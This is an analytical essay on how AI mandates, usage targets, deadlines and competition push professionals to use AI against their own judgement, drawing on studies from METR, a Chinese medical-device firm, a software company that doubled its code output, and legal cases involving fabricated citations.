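Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined the seven people who reported the most extreme gains, at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

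Counting output has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this does not mean eight times as much research but does imply that each researcher became more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which a sceptical programmer would dispute.

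### Are the sceptics outdated or biased?

Professionals' pay and status depend on AI not matching them, so they have an interest in believing that it can't. They may also be judging AI by older versions. Someone who disliked a chatbot's results in 2024 and now uses it only when her boss insists could easily have missed two years of progress.

The charge of self-interest is the weaker of the two. The developers in METR's study had as much reason as anyone to defend human skill, yet they overrated the AI. Epoch's staff were testing whether AI could do their own jobs, but they dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. They now partly automate that step.

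The criticism that professionals' opinions are outdated is stronger. METR's first trial used models that are now well over a year old, and the returning developers' results moved from a slowdown towards a speed-up within months. In Epoch's evaluation, Anthropic's leading model scored 65% in October and its successor scored 82% in November. If the tasks and grading stayed comparable, an opinion formed in the summer would have been too pessimistic by the end of the year.

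Experts notice defects that tests miss, so newer models and higher test scores don't settle whether AI lowers quality. METR (2026) showed this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives AI real programming problems and checks the solutions with automated tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the program.

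The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, so prejudice against AI is an unlikely explanation. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which the projects had accepted in the past, and METR adjusted its results for this strictness. The study has two larger limitations. The models had one attempt and could not respond to criticism, which human contributors normally do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate for current models could be much lower.

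Some of these defects become visible only when someone needs to change the work. Stolze and Strässle interviewed five software practitioners, three of whom described code that ran correctly but did not fit the system around it. One called it "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another could no longer change parts of his system because he couldn't trace why they were built that way. Five interviews can't establish how common this is, but they explain how a manager looking at passed tests and a programmer looking at the code could reach opposite conclusions without either being careless.

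### Where the belief holds in late 2026

Professionals are most likely to be right that AI lowers quality when the work is open-ended and passed on with little revision. In Epoch's tests, the leading models had trouble designing an informative experiment, deciding which result matters and making a chart that communicates one idea clearly. The same is probably true of work that depends on unwritten knowledge of a particular project or client. Developers in METR's study reported that AI made no use of such knowledge, although that was in early 2025.

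Professionals are probably wrong that AI lowers quality on well-defined tasks whose results a competent person can check quickly, such as routine code with good tests, simple data analysis or a standard chart. The leading models often do acceptable work on these tasks, and the remaining errors are easy to find. A professional who still does all of this work by hand is more likely to be losing time than protecting quality.

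The answer also depends on which tool a professional uses. In Epoch's October test, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with well-defined tasks. An employee whose company provides only a cheap model may be right that it lowers the quality of her work, even if published results suggest that the best models would not.

The evidence doesn't settle whether AI lowers quality when experts work on complicated systems they know well. Careful review can apparently keep quality up, as it did in METR's first trial, but studies of real projects suggest that small problems accumulate when review falls short. How much of this risk to accept should depend on the stakes. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees was content for nobody to understand the code of a short-lived prototype, but wanted someone to understand every statement in a database migration, where a mistake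 could destroy records the company needs.

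## What do mandates and usage targets make people do?

An AI mandate limits professionals' freedom to use AI only for the tasks they know it does well. Its effects depend heavily on what the employer counts. Some mandates have led people to try tools they had never used, while others have produced a lot of performative use, where people use AI mainly so that a manager or a dashboard will register it. Pointless queries waste time but don't necessarily make the work worse, so performative use is a different problem from using AI against one's own judgement, though the same target can cause both.

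### From stated expectations to dismissals

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has one of the best-known mandates. Its chief executive, Tobias Lütke, told staff in an April 2025 memo that using AI was now "a baseline expectation" and that performance reviews would include questions about it. By September 2026, he was complaining that AI helps people produce more, but that colleagues then have to spend time fixing the output (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*). He was objecting to careless use, so he could still expect everyone to use AI.

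Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, fired engineers for not setting up its AI coding tools. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had given them a week to do it. He called those who missed the deadline to a Saturday meeting, accepted a few excuses, such as having just come back from a trip, and fired the rest. The next month he wrote that AI produced about 40% of Coinbase's code and that he wanted the share to exceed half by October, although people would still have to review and understand the code.

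The severity of a penalty doesn't always match how much a mandate demands. Coinbase fired people for not setting up an AI tool, which takes minutes and need not affect any code. The medical-device company that Gong and colleagues studied fined people only about 2% of a month's pay, but to be sure of avoiding the fine, they had to find something to ask an AI 200 times a month.

Many employers expect their staff to use AI without ever stating a rule. BetaNews' *Some employees feel so pressured to use AI, they're pretending they are* covers a survey by the recruitment company Howdy.com, in which three-quarters of more than 1,000 full-time US professionals said their employer expected them, officially or unofficially, to use AI. In GDC's game-industry survey, only about 6% said their company made AI tools mandatory. The industries differ, but much of the gap is probably because the Howdy.com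 figure includes unofficial expectations.

Workers can fear the consequences of not using AI even when the expectation to use it is unofficial. One Amazon employee told the newsletter Big Technology that they would end up in the company's performance management system for failing to keep up if their teammates used AI for documents and they didn't. A product manager said AI-written documents were easy to recognise by their buzzwords, and that a document was now "basically just a box to check".

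### Tokenmaxxing

In the spring of 2026, executives in Silicon Valley promoted heavy AI use as a sign of a good employee. They measured use in tokens, the pieces of text, each about three-quarters of a word, that an AI system reads and writes. Trying to use as many as possible became known as tokenmaxxing. According to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something is wrong if an engineer who costs $500,000 isn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to produce tokens, so it profits when employers take this advice. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use.

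At Amazon, an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank scored staff on their activity in Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that some employees climbed the ranking by giving AI agents unnecessary tasks. An agent can work for hours without supervision, so this took the employee almost no effort, while Amazon paid for the computing. A senior vice-president told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026.

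By June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart had also changed course and were limiting their employees' AI use because of cost, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing*. The companies that used AI most heavily were spending $7,500 per employee per month. A consultant at Bain & Company gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers, where even a more ordinary $200 per developer comes to $4 million a month. A spending cap removes the reward for pointless queries, but it doesn't allow employees to work without AI.

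In October 2026, Amazon gave its software engineers something like permission not to use AI, with reservations. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to those engineers, Terkowitz (2026) calls measures such as token counts "deeply flawed" and warns against turning them into targets. He says engineers whose work does not benefit from AI should document why and tell their manager, because this is "a finding, not a failing". But he also advises managers to find out why the people who use AI least, around the 10th percentile, use it so little. Some engineers will always be in the bottom tenth, however much everyone uses AI, and an engineer can leave that group only by using AI more than a colleague does.

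Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, expects engineers to judge for themselves which of the two messages will shape their careers. Tilo notes that it is unclear from the memo whether managers use the figures in formal reviews. Amazon still has a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

### Two hundred queries a month

News reports show that people game AI targets, but not how much. Gong and colleagues could measure the extent because they had the full text and time of every query that employees of the medical-device company sent to its AI assistant.

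The company operates across China and has about 9,000 employees. It built the assistant on DeepSeek, a Chinese family of models, and adapted it to its own technical documents and customer records. On 1 March 2025 it opened the assistant to everyone outside production, about 5,000 people. A month later only 14.8% had tried it. The chief executive's office then required everyone with access to make 200 queries a month. Employees would get a warning if they missed the target once and a 200-yuan fine if they missed it repeatedly.

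Many people then tried the assistant for the first time, and the share who had ever used it reached 46% by the end of April and 59% by the end of June. Despite the threat, about four in ten had not sent a single query after three months of a rule that required 200 a month.

Employees who used the tool aimed for the target of 200 queries a month. In the average month under this target, 12% of active users sent exactly 200 and 95% sent no more than 220. Use also rose near the deadline, from about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month to 7% to 8% on each of the last few days. If employees had asked questions as they came up in their work, they probably would not have stopped at 200 or sent so many queries just before the deadline.

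Gong and colleagues used a language model to sort the queries by relevance to the employee's job. Its labels agreed well with those of three people who sorted a sample of 1,000. Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were personal, off-task or exact repeats of the same person's earlier queries that month. A few of the repeats may have been attempts to get a better answer. But a sensible question about a product counts as work even if the employee ignores the answer, so the share of queries sent only to reach the target could well be higher than 31%.

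### What happened when the company halved the target

In July 2025, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters lowered the requirement to 100. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 adopted the new target that month, 8 adopted it later in the year, and 15 still enforced the old one in December.

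This confusion let Gong and colleagues measure the effect of the lower target, because they could compare branches that had switched with branches that had not over the same months. If every branch had switched at once, a fall in queries could have come from the season or from people tiring of the assistant. As an invented example, suppose queries per person fell from 100 to 65 where the target changed and from 100 to 95 where it did not. Whatever caused the drop of 5 under the old target presumably affected every branch, so the lower target accounts for the other 30. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

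The method assumes that the two sets of branches would have followed parallel paths if none had switched. That seems reasonable because they had similar staff and AI use beforehand, and their query numbers had moved together. In branches that kept the old target, many people went on aiming for 200.

| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower target | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
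| All queries | 28.7 fewer (a 30% fall) | 16.9 to 42.9 fewer |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer | 19.0 to 33.1 fewer |
| Other, work-related queries | 2.7 fewer | 14.2 fewer to 7.5 more |
| Sales (salespeople only) | 7% higher | about 1% to 15% higher |

Repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. The average number of work-related queries barely changed, but employees who had been close to 200 in at least one month sent about 20 fewer, while everyone else sent about 14 more. The people near 200 may have given up some helpful uses of AI, or they may have stopped asking questions that looked work-related but whose answers they never needed.

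The rise in sales is harder to explain. If a query takes two minutes, sending 29 fewer a month saves about an hour, or 0.6% of a 160-hour month. That is far too little to raise sales by 7% on its own. Gong and colleagues suggest that salespeople may also have used the assistant for more relevant tasks, or that rushing to reach 200 queries had kept them from their customers at the end of the month. They can't tell which explanation is right. The estimate comes from a little over 500 salespeople in eight branches, and I would not be surprised if the true effect were near the bottom of its range.

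Gong and colleagues did not measure how good employees thought the assistant's answers were, and could not see whether anyone used them. Their results are good evidence of performative use, but they don't show how many employees let the tool do work they believed they did better themselves. Someone who pastes in the same question 30 times and then does her job as before loses some time, but her work may be no worse.

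### Why effort moves to what the employer counts

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the underlying problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them well. When the employer rewards a measured task, the employee puts more effort into it and less into the others.

In a simple version, an employee spends *q* hours on AI queries and *w* hours on the rest of her job. Her employer can count only the queries, and pays her *b* for each hour she spends on them. She also gets some satisfaction, *g*(*w*), from doing the rest of the job well, though each further hour adds less of it. Her time has a cost, *C*, that depends on the total number of hours. She therefore chooses *q* and *w* to make

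*bq* + *g*(*w*) − *C*(*q* + *w*)

as large as possible. An extra hour costs her the same whichever activity she spends it on. As long as she does some of both, the last hour of each must therefore be worth the same to her, so *g*′(*w*) = *b*. If the employer raises *b*, she has to cut back on the rest of her job until an hour of it is worth that much more. The employer wanted more AI use and has unintentionally bought less of everything else.

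Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores and who therefore neglects their curiosity and creative thinking. They concluded that when an important part of a job is hard to measure, a fixed salary can work better than rewarding the part that is easy to measure.

People stopped at 200 queries because the monthly target, unlike a payment per query, paid nothing extra for the 201st. At an assumed two minutes each, 200 queries take 6.7 hours a month. If the answers don't save at least that much time, people have to find it elsewhere, most easily by cutting work nobody counts, such as reading a document twice or helping a colleague.

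Faking queries takes much less time than sending genuine ones. If pasting in an old question takes ten seconds, 200 of them take 33 minutes. The fine at the medical-device company was worth about three hours' pay. So an employee who expects nothing from the assistant, and thinks only about time and money, would fake the 200 queries. If faking weren't possible, the employee would pay the fine rather than send 200 genuine ones.

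### Measures that are harder to fake

An employer that discovers employees are gaming a measure will look for a better one. Amazon has adopted "normalised deployments", which, as Tilo describes it, tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Armstrong's goal at Coinbase was for AI to write a certain share of all code. Measures like these should waste less time and computing than a token count. But they can also lead employees to use AI more against their own judgement, because employees can meet them only by putting AI's output into real work.

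Imagine an engineer who thinks AI does half of her code changes well and the other half worse than she would. If her manager counts the tokens she uses, she can run an agent on a pointless task and write the second half herself. If he wants AI to write 80% of her changes, she has to hand over 30 out of every 100 that she believes she does better. The code gets worse only if she is right about those 30 and doesn't have time to fix them. She will have less time if her employer has also set out to double its output, as one company did.

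Terkowitz defends some continued use of Amazon's flawed metrics because they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Any such correlation could arise because good engineers adopt new tools sooner, even if AI doesn't help them. It can also weaken once people know that managers are watching the metrics.

At the medical-device company, the total number of queries a salesperson sent in a month had no significant relationship with sales. But 100 extra work-related queries were associated with about 1.8% higher sales, and 100 extra repeated or off-task queries with about 2.5% lower sales. These are only correlations too, and an unusually busy month could affect both queries and sales. Still, a manager who tracked only the total would have missed the difference between helpful and pointless use.

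### How many developers say they overuse AI?

In October 2026 Adaptavist published a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reports these answers:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI use is becoming a formal performance measure | 58% |
| I use AI more than necessary to meet my organisation's expectations | 52% |
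| My employer judges me on how much I use AI, not on the quality of my work | 47% |
| I worry that I could lose my job if I don't use AI | 37% |

Adaptavist recommends that companies stop measuring AI adoption, start measuring outcomes and give developers more support. That may be sound advice, but Adaptavist sells software and consulting to development teams, so it stands to gain if companies conclude that they are managing AI badly and need help.

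The 52% is also easy to misread, because "more than necessary" could mean one unneeded prompt a week or using AI for code that the developer writes better by hand. It does not support Sugue's much stronger opening claim that half of developers use AI mainly to show management that they are adopting it.

Four months earlier, Adaptavist had surveyed 240 developers in the United States and Britain, and 71% said that AI-assisted coding made them better at their job (Lagonsin (2026), in *AI vibe coding boosts output but strains oversight*). The two results are compatible, since a developer can benefit from AI overall and still overuse it because someone is tracking their usage.

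Some people only pretend to use AI. In the Howdy.com survey, 16% admitted that they sometimes do this, and 22% felt pressure to use AI in ways that made them uneasy. An employee who pretends does the work the way she thinks best but misleads her manager about it. The work doesn't suffer, but the employer may buy more of a tool that its staff avoid.

### The case for mandates

People can't judge a tool they have never tried, and many won't try one without a push. At the medical-device company, voluntary use reached 14.8% in the first month, and the share of people who had tried the assistant then tripled within a month of the mandate. Some would presumably have tried it anyway, since it was new, but Gong and colleagues can't say how many because every branch had the mandate.

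One good use can make up for a lot of time spent experimenting. In one example from the company, a salesperson can prepare a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes with the assistant, instead of 40 to 60 minutes by hand. Preparing 8 to 14 of these a month would save the 6.7 hours that 200 queries take. Having to look for uses therefore helps a salesperson who would never otherwise have found this one.

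Some reluctant users also seem to come to value the tool. After the target fell from 200 to 100, a quarter of active users sent more than 110 queries in a month, whereas only 5% had sent more than 220 under the old target. Some were probably still aiming for 200 out of habit, and going past 100 takes less effort than going past 200. But work-related queries also rose among people who had not previously clustered near 200, and they probably would not have asked more of these if they thought the answers were useless.

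The Howdy.com survey suggests the same. In it, 84% said that AI made them more productive. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59% of respondents felt more productive and had an employer who expected them to use AI. People can evidently be satisfied with AI when they are expected to use it, although the survey can't show that the expectation caused the satisfaction.

A mandate can also correct an outdated opinion, because a few weeks with a current model will show a sceptic what it can now do. That is a good reason to make people retry the tools occasionally, but not to set a permanent quota. After six months, an employee knows fairly well which parts of her job the assistant helps with, and her employer would learn more from seeing where she stops using it than from making her meet a quota.

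## How do deadlines and workload lead people to accept weaker work?

Checking is usually the easiest part of a job to cut short, because unverified figures in a report look the same as verified ones, whereas a missing conclusion is obvious. When a deadline is close or work piles up, people therefore tend to check less, and they may pass on AI output that they would have corrected with more time. This can happen even without a usage target or AI mandate.

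People and organisations have limited time and effort, which they divide between preparing for an activity and carrying it out. Hollnagel calls this the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off in *The ETTO Principle*, a book about why normal work sometimes goes wrong. For a programmer reviewing a colleague's code, reading the code is the preparation, and approving it takes one click. According to Hollnagel, people favour thoroughness when safety and quality are their main concerns, and efficiency when output is. They can never maximise both at once, and an activity fails without a minimum of each.

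Hollnagel argues that if everyone tried to be fully thorough, productivity would collapse and safety would not necessarily improve, so the trade-off isn't a sign of laziness. For example, workers who "work to rule" in a labour dispute slow an organisation down by following every rule to the letter. But letting everyone put efficiency first is also dangerous, so he proposes insisting on thoroughness at critical transitions, where one part of a system hands over to another. Code review and a lawyer's final reading of a document before it goes to court are both such transitions, but they come at the end of a piece of work, when the least time is left.

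### Relying on AI against the clock

In an experiment reported in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants used AI to help estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They made 280 estimates under time pressure and 280 without it. Their average reliance on the AI, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.55 under time pressure and 0.49 without it. Their confidence hardly differed, at 3.63 and 3.65 out of 5. These are raw averages, so the difference in reliance could be due to chance. Greater reliance also improves estimates when the AI is right.

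*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) measures appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Under time pressure, people relied on the AI's advice less appropriately and were slightly less accurate. Participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but they still relied on it less appropriately and were less accurate overall.

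A small rise in average reliance on AI may hide large changes in a few people. In pilot studies for *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), many participants said they had either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. If time pressure moves a few people from the first group to the second, average reliance rises only a little, but those people have almost stopped checking the AI's answers.

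These experiments don't establish whether people relied on the AI out of automation bias or had doubts but no time to act on them. They also provide little evidence about the effects of pressure that lasts for months.

### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He would measure productivity by the number of code changes per engineer that went into the company's products each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, published in July 2026, examines what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

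The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare developers whose AI use changed with colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI, and developers who went on to use it more gained more. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Part of the increase came in early 2026, when output rose for everyone at once, including people who did not use the AI tools, so the researchers can't say how much of the increase AI caused. They estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09. They consider this close to a best case, because the company set no limit on spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code, where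 the gains were largest.

The typical change grew, so developers did not meet the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so the average reviewer had twice as many changes to review.

| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
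| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person commented on | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The table shows that the share of changes approved without comment stayed at 50%, but the number approved this way rose sharply because there were many more changes in total. The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while the number of changes they commented on stayed at about three a month. Among changes that a person reviewed, the share approved without comment rose from about 56% to about 70%.

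Reviewers can approve a change carefully without commenting on it. Some code needs no comment, and the automated reviewers may have raised small points that colleagues used to raise. But the company didn't get faster at careful review. Before the increase, 90% of changes that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours, compared with about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by having people comment on a smaller share of its changes.

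### From thirty minutes to fifteen

A reviewer with ten hours a week for reviewing can spend 30 minutes on each of 20 changes. If she gets 40 changes, she has 15 minutes for each. If the changes also grow from 35 lines to 61, as the median change did at this company, her time per line falls from about 51 seconds to 15. She has more time for each change if more of them go through without human review. If the share that people review fell from 89% to 68%, as it did at the company, she would have about 31 changes to review instead of 40, or just under 20 minutes for each.

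The effect on quality could be larger than the effect on time. Suppose that one change in 20 contains a serious flaw, and that every 15 minutes of reading catches half of the flaws that remain. With 20 changes a week and 30 minutes for each, the reviewer gets one flawed change on average and has a 25% chance of missing the flaw, so she misses about one every four weeks. With 40 changes and 15 minutes for each, she gets two flawed ones on average and has a 50% chance of missing each flaw, so she misses about one a week, four times as many as before.

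In this example, the share of changes with a missed flaw doubles. At the company, the share of changes that undid earlier ones (reverts) fell slightly, whereas a similar increase in missed flaws should have raised it. Developers who adopted AI also did not have to revert a larger share of their work. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the code.

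This is evidence against the idea that rushed review quickly fills a product with broken code. The automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or engineers may never have found many flaws in the extra 15 minutes. A manager at the company could reasonably say that engineers used to review routine changes too thoroughly.

Reverts are a narrow measure, though. Engineers revert a change only if they notice a problem and trace it to that change, and with fewer people reading the code, some problems may take longer to find. The figures also leave out service failures and most of the harm from code that works now but is hard to understand or modify later. The company may also have applied its "created by AI" label mainly to safer changes.

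Failures can also increase when the failure rate stays the same, because there are more changes. If 2% of changes need reverting, 1,000 changes lead to 20 reverts and 3,000 lead to 60. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer submitted 1.8 times as many changes as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. This may be worthwhile for a company that sells customer-support software, but perhaps not where one failure can kill someone.

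The records also contain nothing about what reviewers believed. Someone who approved a change without comment may have thought it was excellent, or may have accepted it against her own judgement, knowing she hadn't read it properly.

### The productivity pressure paradox

Deadlines can also make people use AI less. For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 developers, chosen in 27 pairs, at a large multinational software company that strongly promotes AI. The two developers in each pair had the same manager, job title, seniority and main programming language, but one used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, much more than the other. Over eight weeks in April and May 2025, the typical frequent user worked with Copilot on 33 days and the typical infrequent user on 5.5.

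The researchers interviewed the infrequent user first, which let them ask the frequent user how they had dealt with the same obstacles in the same codebase. Many frequent users had experimented, broken tasks into smaller parts and kept trying when the tool failed, while infrequent users more often gave up after a bad result.

Many developers said they did not have time to learn to use the tool well. Managers expected faster work because developers now had AI, which often meant tighter deadlines. Without time to experiment, developers went back to the methods they knew. One described trying Copilot, getting discouraged and thinking, "let me just get this done and then I'll get to it". Miller and colleagues call this the productivity pressure paradox, in which the demand for immediate gains keeps people from learning how to achieve them.

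Suppose a tool takes 20 hours to learn and then saves two hours a week. After ten weeks of use, it has saved as much time as it took to learn, but a developer with no free hours can't set aside the 20 hours. If her manager also assumes that she has the two extra hours from the first week, she has even less time to learn.

Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because one person in each pair the study compared used the tool often despite having the same manager as the other. One developer had set aside a whole day to learn it, while a teammate stuck to uses that others had already tested. The study is limited to volunteers at one company, counts only their use of Copilot and relies on what they said about their own productivity.

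People in a hurry usually choose the method they expect to finish soonest. A developer who hasn't learned the AI tool will write the code herself, while one who has used it every day for a year will probably use the AI draft, perhaps with less checking than she would like. Pressure could therefore delay the adoption of AI at first and encourage overuse later, so the paradox may not conflict with the idea that deadlines make people accept weaker AI work. However, no study here follows the same people through both stages.

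### When saved time becomes the new norm

People can use the time a tool saves to check their work, unless their employer expects more output instead. The report writer in the earlier example needs 10 hours for a report without AI, 4 hours with AI, and 7 hours if she checks the AI draft properly. At first, she can check every draft and deliver five or six good reports in a 40-hour week. Then her manager notices that some colleagues deliver ten, and makes ten the norm. She can meet that norm in 40 hours only if she leaves the AI drafts unchecked, because ten reports would take her 70 hours with checking and 100 hours without AI.

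When the tool was introduced, the writer could have declined to use it without losing anything. Under the new norm, she would fall six reports short without it. Her manager never told her to use AI or to stop checking, but he set her workload as if she would do both.

*At What Cost?* (Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues, 2026) cites research on earlier technologies which found that standards of performance tend to rise after efficiency improves. The paper argues for more research on developers' well-being and contains no new data on AI. Miller and colleagues' interviews with developers provide some direct evidence. One developer expected that "the bar is gonna be raised every year", whether or not the tools made people more productive.

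Records from the company that doubled its code changes are also consistent with this. Developers there used AI to do more work rather than to finish the same work sooner. They worked on 15.2 days in April 2026, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the additional output, so most of it came from doing more each day.

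Evidence on burnout is weaker than it first appears. *From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2026) analysed survey answers from 442 people who work in software. It combined workload and pressure to use AI into one measure of job demands. People whose job demands were one standard deviation above average tended to score about 0.4 standard deviations higher on burnout, after adjusting for attitudes to AI and job resources (control over their work and support for learning AI). People with more job resources reported less burnout (a coefficient of −0.36).

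Feng and colleagues conclude that adopting AI increases burnout by increasing job demands. However, their analysis of burnout doesn't include how much people used AI, and some of the statements about workload, such as "My job requires me to work harder", don't mention AI. Overworked people were probably more exhausted than others even before AI. Everyone also answered only once, so exhaustion may have made an ordinary workload feel heavier, rather than a heavy workload causing the exhaustion.

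In the survey's written comments, participants linked the pressure to AI more directly. One wrote that "the tools are fine" but that their effect on leaders' expectations was "absolutely awful". Another said people spent longer cleaning up after AI than they would have spent writing the code themselves. The first participant may be happy to use AI and object only to the pace, while the second may be using it against their own judgement. A lighter workload would help both, but the second also needs permission to write the code by hand.

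### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers have produced the best-documented cases of unchecked AI work outside software. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, or quotations from real ones, and some lawyers have filed documents containing these inventions in court. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material.

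The database contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

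Many of the people who cite invented decisions in these cases represent themselves and may not know how to look up a real one. Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law centre at Stanford University, found 114 American cases involving lawyers or paralegals in an earlier version of the database. A count of court decisions also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and rises when judges check more often, so it can't show what share of filings contain fabrications. An opinion article in Fortune (2025) argued that the lawyers who get caught are outliers among the many who use AI.

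For 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published in September 2025, journalists read court records from dozens of American cases to find out how lawyers explained themselves. Several said that they had been short of time:

- A lawyer in Indiana had three days to file a brief. He asked a paralegal to draft it and said that he had no time to review the draft carefully.
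- A lawyer in South Carolina blamed "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology".
- Lawyers in Michigan were preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when their internet connection failed. They said that they normally verified AI output strictly, but missed errors that night.

But lawyers most often blamed their assistants. Others said they hadn't known that AI could invent cases, or cited illness, bereavement or computer trouble.

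We have good reason to doubt these explanations. The lawyers gave them to judges who were deciding how to punish them, so they had an incentive to present a careless habit as a one-time lapse. Citing a lack of time may even reduce the punishment. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he also took responsibility for its errors, which may have influenced the judge more.

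A court can easily verify some of these claims because it knows what deadline it set. It is harder to tell whether the deadline explains why a lawyer didn't check the citations. If confirming that a cited case exists takes two minutes, checking a brief with 30 citations takes an hour, which a lawyer with three days can usually find. Reading all 30 decisions to confirm that they support the argument takes much longer, so lack of time is a better excuse for misreading a real case than for citing one that doesn't exist. Nearly all lawyers have deadlines, so measuring how much deadlines raise the risk of such errors would require a comparison with lawyers who filed accurate briefs.

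Ignorance was a more believable excuse in 2023 than it is now. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Carla Wale, who directs a law library at the University of Washington, said she was surprised people were "still doing this when it's been in the news". Lawyers may still be wrong about which tools are safe. One in Louisiana checked her citations with an AI-assisted version of a well-known legal research service, which she believed was reliable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering.

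Few of these lawyers clearly used AI against their own judgement. A lawyer who didn't know that a chatbot could invent cases trusted it too much, and one whose assistant secretly used AI never chose to use it. The Michigan lawyers come closest, if their account is true. They knew that AI output needed checking and had a procedure for checking it, but filed the document anyway when time ran out.

A workload that regularly leaves no time for checking could explain repeated errors better than a single emergency can. In December 2025, a federal court in Mississippi disqualified lawyers over a filing that contained fabricated and misrepresented cases. Charlotin records that the court identified five other cases in which the same firm or lawyer had admitted misusing AI, even though the lawyers had attended training. The court ordered an audit of all their past filings.

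## Why does competition keep people using tools they distrust?

Professionals who set their own workload, such as freelance translators, can turn down jobs that leave no time for checking, but clients may then give the work to someone who does it faster with AI. Translators may end up using machine drafts that they think make their work worse because their rivals use them. If their rivals feel the same way, they could all be in a collective trap, where each person gains by using a product although all would be better off if nobody used it.

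Many professionals feel that competition leaves them no choice but to use AI. It is much less certain that using it makes them all worse off, because they would behave the same way if it made them all better off.

### The game for two professionals

Suppose two professionals, Anna and Ben, compete for the same clients, and each decides whether to use AI. The numbers below measure how well off each is overall, including income, free time and pride in their work. Anna's number comes first.

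| | Ben abstains | Ben uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anna uses AI** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben abstains, Anna gets 4 by using AI and 3 by abstaining. If Ben uses AI, she gets 2 by using it and 1 by abstaining. Each does better with AI whatever the other does, so they both use it and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Telling Anna and Ben about the drawbacks of AI would not help, since they may already know them.

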